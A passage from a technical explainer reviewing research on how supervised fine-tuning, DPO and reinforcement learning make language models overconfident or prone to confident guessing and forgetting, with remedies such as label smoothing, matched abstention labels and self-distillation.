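| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. Adding the chat template raised ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by another 1.1, so most of the increase in ECE came from the change in the weights. The size of the increase varied widely, and it was larger for the smaller model in each of the three families. Gemma 3 4B ended with an ECE nearly four times that of Llama 3.1 70B.

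A high ECE would matter less if the confidence scores still ranked right answers above wrong ones, because software could then rescale them. The evidence on ranking is mixed. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled twelve answers per question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, and used the variation among the answers to predict which were right. On trivia questions, the AUROC was 87.5% for the base model and 79.2% for the chat model. The chat model's answers also depended more on how the question was phrased. Spreading the twelve samples over six paraphrases raised the chat model's AUROC to 83.6% but barely helped the base model.

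Chat models newer than Llama 2 (2023) are still usually more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five of these newer models on seven tasks and found average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81. Their calibration was weaker, with average ECEs from 0.11 to 0.26, and their confidence tended to be close to 0 or 1.

### Two ways to score a stated percentage

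These results concern probabilities, which most users never see. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. They compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. After tuning, ECE computed from probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, while ECE computed from stated percentages fell in six and rose in three.

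Llama 3.1 8B shows how this can happen. Each cell gives the figure for the base model and then the tuned one, in percent:

| Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 |
| MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 |

On ARC-Easy, the tuned model answered no more questions correctly than the base model, but its average stated confidence rose by 41 points. This improved its calibration, because the base model's stated confidence had been far below its accuracy.

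The averages suggest that tuning did not make the model better at judging its own answers. The tuned model's stated confidence stayed near 91% on all three tests, although its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. The base model's confidence stayed near 48%. Tuning seems to have replaced one roughly constant confidence level with another. The higher level is closer to the actual accuracy on tests where accuracy is above about 70% and further from it on harder tests, which matches the table. Averages can hide useful variation between questions, so settling the point would require a measure of discrimination.

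The base model's 48% also shows that a model's probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not. On MMLU, its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.5%, but its stated percentages had an ECE of 16.6%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got less favorable results for stated percentages, which were worse calibrated after tuning in all six of their chat models. Part of the difference is that Proskurina and colleagues asked models to rate only the answer they had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them to rate every option in turn, including the three out of four that were wrong.

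Suppose a model says "50%" about everything before tuning and "90%" about everything afterward, while choosing the right answer 80% of the time throughout:

| What the model rates | Share that is right | ECE before tuning | ECE after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its chosen answer | 80% | 30 points | 10 points |
| All four options | 25% | 25 points | 65 points |

The same change in behavior improves results on one test and makes them much worse on the other. Rating only the chosen answer is closer to what a user experiences, since a patient who asks about a drug sees one answer with one percentage. But rating every option shows whether the model would give a wrong answer low confidence. If it gives all four options 90%, the patient can't tell from the percentage when the model has chosen a wrong one.

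### More confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question and one of the question's answer options, either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

Models rated answers higher when the answers appeared in their own turn, a pattern the team calls ownership bias. Across the six models, the average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 when the model chose from a scale of words from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The pattern also appeared on mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options.

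Since exactly one of the four options is right, a consistent model's ratings for a question should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own replies, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the team asked. When the options appeared in the user's message, it ranged from 135% to 243%. The models were overconfident in both cases, but much more so about their own replies.

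Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. The team suggests that when an answer appears in a model's own turn, the model treats that as evidence that it had good grounds for giving it. SFT data might encourage this, because few example conversations show an assistant giving an answer and then rating it as doubtful, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Some of the effect on percentages may come from the wording, since one prompt said "your answer" and the other said "the answer".

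The result fits the snowballing experiments, in which models defended false claims within a conversation but rejected many of them in a new one. It also suggests that developers can improve calibration without retraining by copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking for a rating there. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the team asked for the rating. It doesn't change the tone of the original answer.

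### Is supervised fine-tuning to blame?

Most released chat models have had further training after SFT, so comparing them with their base models can't show which stage harmed calibration. Studies that examine the stages separately have conflicting results.

The best evidence in favor of SFT comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT only, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers where one is preferred. The base and SFT-only models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was badly miscalibrated.

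Their theory offers a reason. SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so a model lowers it by matching its probabilities to the frequencies in the data. The DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is different:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right), \qquad r(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

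Here $r(y)$ is how many times more probable the answer has become since DPO began, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For any one pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. No term in the loss ties an answer's probability to how often such answers are right. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, since it shifts probability toward whatever earns reward, and the models that supply the reward often give confident answers higher scores.

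*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also finds the largest increases after SFT. It follows Tülu 3 8B from its Llama 3.1 base through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The final model made 852 confident errors, 13.7 times as many as the base model and 37% more than the DPO version. But the probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated at every stage, starting with SFT.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) are more critical of SFT in *BaseCal*. They tested checkpoints of Olmo 2, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On trivia questions, the model was worse calibrated after every post-training stage, including SFT, than it had been as a base model.

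The choice of confidence measure may explain some of this conflict. Tan and colleagues averaged the token probabilities in a single answer, while Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning. Suppose a base model answers Paris 60% of the time, using three different wordings, and SFT teaches it to use just one. The average token probability rises because the model no longer splits probability among wordings, but the share of answers that mean Paris can stay at 60%.

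Wording can't explain the results on multiple-choice tests, where confidence comes from the relative probabilities of fixed options. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three base models themselves, with no preference or reinforcement learning afterward. They then tested the models on translated versions of MMLU-style questions. These are the results for SFT on a Tülu 3 dataset:

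| ECE, base model → after SFT | GlobalMMLU (42 languages) | MMLU-ProX (29 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 → 0.073 | 0.143 → 0.163 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 → 0.066 | 0.150 → 0.129 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 → 0.185 | 0.040 → 0.100 |

Calibration got worse in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Mistral 7B on MMLU-ProX, where confidence rose but so did accuracy, from 23.8% to 31.2%. Confidence rose even in languages that were probably missing from the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, for instance, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, so newly learned facts can't account for the rise.

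These results are consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Tülu 3 consists mostly of chat-style requests, which are very different from a multiple-choice exam in Yoruba. When the training data match the test, SFT can improve calibration. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on data covering the same seven tasks they used for testing. The average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and the AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Training on the same data with DPO or a form of reinforcement learning made confidence less reliable.

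This is good evidence that the training objective matters, but it doesn't show that ordinary SFT is harmless to calibration. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, which typical chat datasets lack, so the procedure partly taught the confidence that the team measured.

Training length may also matter. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers usually stop pretraining a language model before its loss on unseen text starts to rise, but often train image classifiers past that point, and the classifiers become overconfident. SFT can involve several passes over a small dataset, which could push a language model past the same point.

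*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) looks at ordinary fine-tuning for specific tasks. It combines six models, three tasks (translation into Afrikaans, reading comprehension and school mathematics) and twelve confidence scores, for 216 configurations. Its measure is a form of discrimination rather than ECE. The procedure discards the least confident answers first and tracks the average quality of those that remain:

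$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{confidence}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each AUC is the area under the resulting quality curve. A score of 1 means confidence ranks the answers perfectly by quality, and 0 means the ranking is no better than chance. After SFT, the score fell in 112 configurations (43 significantly) and rose in 104 (47 significantly).

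The even split may be partly an artifact rather than evidence that the effect of SFT is unpredictable. Two of the twelve scores are average token probability, which is high when a model is confident, and average token entropy, which is high when it is unsure. Their published changes have opposite signs in all 18 pairings of model and task, and are usually almost equal in size. For BART on reading comprehension, they are +0.626 and −0.638. This pattern would appear if the analysis had not reversed the entropy scores before ranking the answers. Average token probability alone improved in 13 of the 18 pairings and got worse in 5, four of them on mathematics.

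In the study, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident while its answer got worse on 51% of the reading questions between the first pass over the data and the end of training. The reverse happened on 12%. In one example, a model first said correctly that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After SFT, it said that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. On some tasks, confidence was also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data, whether or not the answers were better.

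The evidence suggests that SFT on ordinary chat data usually makes a model somewhat overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question, and that preference and reinforcement learning often increase this overconfidence. The training objective doesn't make overconfidence inevitable, so it may be possible to correct it during SFT.

### Label smoothing as a repair

In ordinary SFT, the target probability is 1 for the token in the training example and 0 for every other token. However confident the model already is, it can lower the loss by becoming more so. Label smoothing replaces this target with a slightly less certain one. For a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and a smoothing rate $\varepsilon$, the target for token $k$ is

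$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k = y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

where $y$ is the token in the example. With a rate of 0.1 and 100,000 tokens, the target is just over 0.9 for the example's token and one in a million for each of the others.

Training changes a token's raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the model's current probability. Ordinary SFT sets the target for the example's token at 1, so if the model already gives that token a probability of 0.99, training still raises the score by an amount proportional to 0.01. Label smoothing lowers the target to about 0.9, so training raises the score only until the probability reaches that level. At 0.99, it lowers the score by an amount proportional to 0.09.

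Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three base models on three public datasets, with and without a smoothing rate of 0.1. The table shows the ECE on MMLU without smoothing and then with it:

| | Alpaca data | Tülu 3 data | OpenHermes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
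| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE every time and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The choice of training data also affected calibration. Without smoothing, Llama 3 8B's calibration error was three times as high after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes.

The later multilingual study found that smoothing helped across languages too, though it did not always restore the base model's calibration. On GlobalMMLU, Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 0.023 as a base model, 0.073 after plain SFT on Tülu 3, and 0.038 after SFT with smoothing.

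Smoothing helped less with the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues trace this to the size of the model's internal vectors. A model computes its raw scores from its final vector, and a shorter vector limits how far apart those scores can be. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct. Gemma 2 2B is also small and has an even larger vocabulary, but smoothing helped it greatly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the way Gemma caps its raw scores.

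A more basic limitation is that smoothing lowers the target by the same amount for a fact the model knows well as for one it has never seen. That can correct general overconfidence, but it gives the model no new information about which of its answers are wrong. Both smoothing studies report accuracy and calibration error but not AUROC, so they can't show whether smoothing makes errors easier to spot.

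Tan and colleagues leave the chat model unchanged and use its base model to measure confidence in its answers. The chat model writes the answer, the base model assigns a probability to each token, and the average of those probabilities is the confidence score. On trivia questions, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.173 to 0.031. On Natural Questions, a harder set, ECE fell only from 0.453 to 0.246.

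Running a second model takes extra computation, so the team also trained a linear map from the chat model's final internal state to the base model's. It worked almost as well, with ECEs of 0.039 and 0.249 on the same two tests. The chat model's internal state evidently still holds much of the information behind the base model's better-calibrated confidence, even though the chat model's output probabilities no longer reflect it.

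## How ordinary fine-tuning teaches confident guessing

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model assign too much probability to its answers. It can also leave the probability spread over many answers and still teach the model to state one of them without hedging. This can happen even when every answer in the training data is true, if some depend on facts the model doesn't have.

### How true answers can teach a model to make things up

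John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 lecture. According to The Decoder, he pictures the facts from pretraining as a graph inside the model, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from it. Suppose one training example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph contains that fact, the model learns to answer from the graph. Another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the film wasn't in the pretraining text, this example trains the model to give an answer even when the graph doesn't contain one.

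Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already put the point in terms of probability. Behavior cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations, and SFT is one form of it. Let $h$ stand for whatever the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. To the model, the demonstrator's text $x$ has probability

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then writing as if the guess were an observation. An annotator who has read the plaque on the regional hospital writes "It opened in 1911." A model that imitates the annotator guesses a year from a vague prior and states it just as confidently.

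Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates Schulman's argument and separates two things a model might learn from an example it can't answer. It may memorize that one example, which does little harm or good, or it may generalize and learn to produce something that looks like an answer. Developers want models to generalize, and they can't easily remove the harmful examples because annotators don't know what the model knows.

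Schulman also predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, as in the Alpaca project, would hallucinate more often. Goldberg adds that these models might copy ChatGPT's abstentions on questions they could have answered.

Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two good objections. One cited OpenAI's InstructGPT study, in which models hallucinated less after SFT than before it or after reinforcement learning. But that study measured hallucination on tasks where the answer should come from a text in the prompt, and Goldberg's argument covers only questions the model must answer from its own knowledge. The other objection was that SFT usually updates all of a model's weights, so it might add the missing fact to the graph. Answering this second objection required experiments that sorted training examples by what the model already knew.

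### The best blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out what a model gains by learning to guess. For a familiar example, pretraining has already linked the question to its answer, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen the link. An unfamiliar example has no such link, so the model can't easily lower its loss one question at a time. It can still lower the total by giving every unfamiliar question the same distribution of responses:

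$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i)\,\in\, D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}\bigl(P(y), s_i\bigr).$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $x_i$ is a question and $s_i$ is its training signal, which in SFT is the target response. The paper calls the distribution $P(y)$ a "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on $x_i$. The hypothesis is that a model learns this guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

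When a model doesn't know the answers to unfamiliar examples, it minimizes the SFT loss by matching the frequencies of the responses in those examples. If the answer is B for half of them and C for the other half, giving each of those letters a probability of 0.5 results in an average loss of 0.69 per example. The average loss is 1.39 if the model spreads probability evenly over A to D, and about 2.3 if it puts 99% on B and 1% on C.

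In one experiment, two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were trained on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The first copy's training data had correct answers spread evenly across the four letters. In the second copy's data, the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both copies favored the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities moved toward 25% for each letter and the second copy's toward 50% each for B and C, whatever the right answer was.

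The blind guess also explains why a made-up answer sounds certain. If a thousand training examples about obscure hospitals each answer with "It opened in" and a year, the model learns to give those three words a probability close to 1 because they never change. The years do change, so the best it can do is spread its probability over plausible ones. It therefore states a more or less random year without hedging.

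Repeated sampling, the method Nakkiran and colleagues used, would still reveal the uncertainty, but a patient who asks once sees only one confident answer.

### Where to put the "I don't know" labels

A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. To sort the training examples, the team showed the base model a few sample questions and answers, drew twelve answers to each new question, and classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the same questions with different labels:

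| Training labels | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | Result as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | True answer | True answer | More and more wrong answers |
| Matched abstention | True answer | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| Random abstention | True answer or "I don't know", at random | True answer or "I don't know", at random | The rate of "I don't know" stays about the same |

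The second and third datasets had equal numbers of "I don't know" labels, but only the second model learned to abstain when it didn't know the answer.

The loss explains why. For simplicity, suppose that half the examples are unfamiliar and that the model chooses only between starting an answer and starting "I don't know".

- With matched labels, a model that ignores its own familiarity with the question can do no better than 50% for each, at a cost of 0.69 per example. A model that detects familiarity perfectly pays almost nothing. Training therefore strengthens any internal signal that predicts ignorance.
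- With random labels, "I don't know" is the target for half the familiar questions and half the unfamiliar ones. The cost is 0.69 with or without the signal, so training has no reason to connect the signal to the phrase.
- With true answers only, the model pays almost nothing if it always answers. The signal is useless here too.

This result supports Schulman's diagnosis but weakens Goldberg's conclusion from it, that supervised training can't teach truthful answering and developers must use reinforcement learning. SFT did teach a model when to abstain, at least on trivia. But someone first had to test the base model on every training question, and methods that relabel or rewrite answers depend on that step.

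The experiment also tested an easy version of the problem, since the test questions came from the same source as the training questions and each had one short answer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. For example, a question may involve two drugs, one that appears often in the model's training data and one that rarely does. Answering only "I don't know" would then leave out useful information about the first drug.

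### Rewards can teach guessing too

The blind guess isn't peculiar to SFT. In reinforcement learning, it becomes whichever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. The team compared two reward schemes on MMLU, with a fifth option, E, for abstaining:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scheme | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| Second scheme | +2 | −3 | 0 |

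A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is more than abstaining scores in the first scheme and less than it scores in the second. As questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first scheme guessed more and the model trained on the second abstained more. The same happened on TriviaQA.

Under the second scheme, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right scores $5p - 3$ on average, so answering raises the expected score only when $p$ is above 60%. Under the first, it does so whenever $p$ is above zero.

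Before reinforcement learning, SFT had taught both models to abstain half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. Goldberg explains that such a stage may be necessary because a reward can't encourage "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Schulman similarly proposed using SFT to teach models phrases for expressing doubt and reinforcement learning to teach them when to use those phrases.

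Reward models, which predict how good an answer is, have the same weakness. Developers use them when checking every answer would cost too much. Kang and colleagues trained one on data in which every unfamiliar answer was correct, and it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar answers in general. When every unfamiliar answer in the data was false, it learned to give them low scores.

A reward model that overrates claims it can't check will push a chat model toward invention. To avoid this, the team trained a "conservative" reward model on answers sampled from the same base model. That base model tends to be wrong about things it doesn't know, so the unfamiliar answers in the data mostly had low scores. The share of true facts in the resulting texts was:

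| | Ordinary SFT | Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The gains came largely from less detailed answers. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog and its owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model called the show a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

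### Learning new facts and losing old ones

The objection that SFT might just add the missing facts turned out to be partly right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured what happens when a model does learn them. They needed a finer sorting than familiar and unfamiliar, so they put each question to a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, with ten different prompts, each containing four random examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers in all. The method, called SliCK, has four levels:

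| Level | Most probable answer | Random samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with every prompt | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

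"Unknown" is stricter than Kang's "unfamiliar", which includes questions the model gets right in five of twelve samples. Even so, 36% of the questions in the EntityQuestions dataset were Unknown to PaLM 2-S.

The team built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts and tracked accuracy on separate test questions. The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, but test accuracy had fallen, and it fell most when the share of Unknown facts was high.

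A simple linear equation fits the results well, with an $R^2$ of 0.86:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the set is Unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The model trained on such a set did drop 4.2 points from its peak, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

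Accuracy also fell on the facts the model had known best. After training only on Unknown examples, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

Early stopping avoids most of the late fall in accuracy, though the best stopping point may differ between tasks when a developer trains on many at once. Relabeling the Unknown examples as "I don't know" also prevented the fall. A model trained on MaybeKnown facts scored 43.6% overall, against 40.5% for one trained only on the best-known (HighlyKnown) facts, because it had become better at recalling facts it knew less reliably.

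Gekhman and colleagues interpret their results as support for the behavioral account. Their main evidence is that learning unknown facts of one kind also harmed answers to other kinds of question. Learning unknown locations, for instance, could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The coefficient for the harm from learning Unknown facts was 3.0 for kinds of question absent from training, compared with 8.3 for kinds in the training set. A general habit of ungrounded answering could explain why the harm spread, but it doesn't so easily explain why the harm was nearly three times as large for the kinds of question in the training set.

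### Protecting what the model already knows

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat the same effect as forgetting. They define a hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question the model got right before fine-tuning. They trained their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training.

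In the first pass or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the Unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy did not fall this way when the team left the Unknown facts out of training, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

One remedy is self-distillation, which penalizes a model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. The team trained the model for one pass on known facts, saved a frozen copy as the "teacher", and continued on the full dataset with the loss

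$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{KL}\bigl(p^{(\tau)}_{\text{teacher},\,j} \,\big\|\, p^{(\tau)}_{\theta,\,j}\bigr).$$

The first term is the usual SFT loss. The second measures how far the model's predictions $p_\theta$ have moved from the teacher's, averaged over the $n$ token positions. The constant $\lambda$, set to 1, weights this second term. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.5, sharpens both distributions so the comparison gives more weight to the most likely tokens.

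It may seem odd that a model can learn a new fact while staying close to a teacher that doesn't know it. The simplest case, with $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, shows how. If the teacher gives token $k$ a probability $q_k$ and the training answer is token $a$, the combined loss is lowest at

$$p_k = \frac{\mathbb{1}[k = a] + q_k}{2}.$$

The new answer gets at least half the probability, which makes it the model's first choice. The other answers share the rest in the teacher's proportions, so unlike in label smoothing, more of it goes to answers to which the teacher gave a higher probability. In a later test, the team applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, and it worked about as well. Applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help.

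The other remedy is to freeze part of the network. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store many of the facts. These are the results at the end of training:

| What the team trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
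| All weights, ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All weights, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation reduced the fall from about 15 points to about 2, with little loss of new learning. Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but almost no new facts, so there were few to displace the old ones.

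Self-distillation worked similarly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Freezing was less dependable in these larger models. Training the whole attention block no longer prevented forgetting, so the team had to train only one of the block's weight matrices.

A model is more likely to lose facts that it only half knows. Ordinary SFT lowered the small model's accuracy on MaybeKnown facts by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, and the larger models lost 18 or 19 points. Most questions about uncommon diseases probably involve facts of this kind. Training on known facts alone also carried a risk, since accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts dropped from roughly 16% to below 5%.

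Developers don't usually train on clean lists of facts, so the team repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose answers contain facts only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary SFT, 1.7 below with self-distillation and 0.9 below with attention-only training. The methods ranked in the same order as in the controlled experiments, but these figures exaggerate the losses because the peak was the best score from any of the runs. Compared with its own starting point, the ordinary SFT model lost 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions.

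### Why learning one fact damages another

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the forgetting. The first is Schulman's behavioral explanation, that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. The second is limited capacity, with new facts displacing old ones as storage fills up. The third is interference, in which a new fact disturbs old facts that have similar internal representations.

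To separate them, the team invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training procedure were the same for both groups, and the model learned all the new facts in each.

Accuracy on real locations fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 points with random identifiers at any scale from a thousand facts to a million. This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause of the larger drop, because a million facts about random identifiers also have to be stored.

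The team then replaced one or two tokens in each invented name with pieces of random identifiers, and compared the effect of 10,000 facts of each type. Similarity here is the average cosine between the base model's internal vectors for the new names and for real cities, measured before fine-tuning:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
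| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory predicts this order. Suppose the network stores each fact as a link between a vector $k$ for the place, called its key, and a vector $u$ for the country. One training step on a new fact with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place by

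$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the names have similar keys. If this happens often enough, Greece overtakes Italy. A random identifier pushes just as hard, but along a direction that Milan's key barely shares.

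The theory predicts the order correctly but the amounts poorly. It predicts that forgetting grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap. If the cosines in the table measured that overlap, a million random identifiers would cause far more forgetting than 10,000 name-like places, since 1,000,000 × 0.45² is about 200,000 and 10,000 × 0.71² is about 5,000. In the experiments, the identifiers caused at most 4 points of forgetting, while the places caused 10.3. The raw cosines probably overstate the overlap that matters, because a language model's vectors tend to share a large common component. Kaplan and colleagues offer the theory only as a guide to orderings.

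Many drug names share stems, such as "-pril" for one class of blood pressure drugs. If interference works this way in medicine, teaching a model about a new drug could make it less accurate about an older one with a similar name, though none of these experiments tested that.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe a different mechanism. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught a base model some of these facts in extra pretraining, so they knew which facts were new to it during SFT. When every training example about one attribute was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model also paid less attention to the person's name when it began its answer. Even a small amount of data did serious damage if it contained no known facts of that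 type.

A model that barely uses the name has to guess from the rest of the question, which is very close to Kang's blind guess. Mixing in known facts makes the name useful again for predicting the answer. That may be why a few known examples near the end of training restored attention to the name and reduced the errors. Errors also spread more easily to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning, which could explain some of the spillover that Gekhman and colleagues observed.

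### Guessing and forgetting are different failures

The results with random identifiers count against one version of the behavioral account, in which every unknown fact makes a model more likely to guess about everything. They are compatible with the version that Kang and colleagues tested, in which the model learns to guess when a question is unfamiliar and can still answer familiar ones correctly. A model could also learn to answer strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" with an arbitrary country without doing the same for Milan.

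Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a model lost facts it had known, while Kang and colleagues studied how a model responds to questions it could never answer. Interference can explain why a model that once placed Milan in Italy now says Greece, but not why a model that never knew when a hospital opened gives a year instead of saying it doesn't know, since there was no stored fact to damage.

Self-distillation protects old facts, but its teacher has already been trained on examples that all give an answer, so it would probably preserve the habit of always answering. Training only the attention layers teaches the same format and probably the same habit. Unlike these two methods, matched "I don't know" labels give the model examples of admitting ignorance. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, they also stopped the late loss of accuracy, possibly because the model no longer had any new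 facts to absorb.

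## Training answers that respect the limits of the model's knowledge

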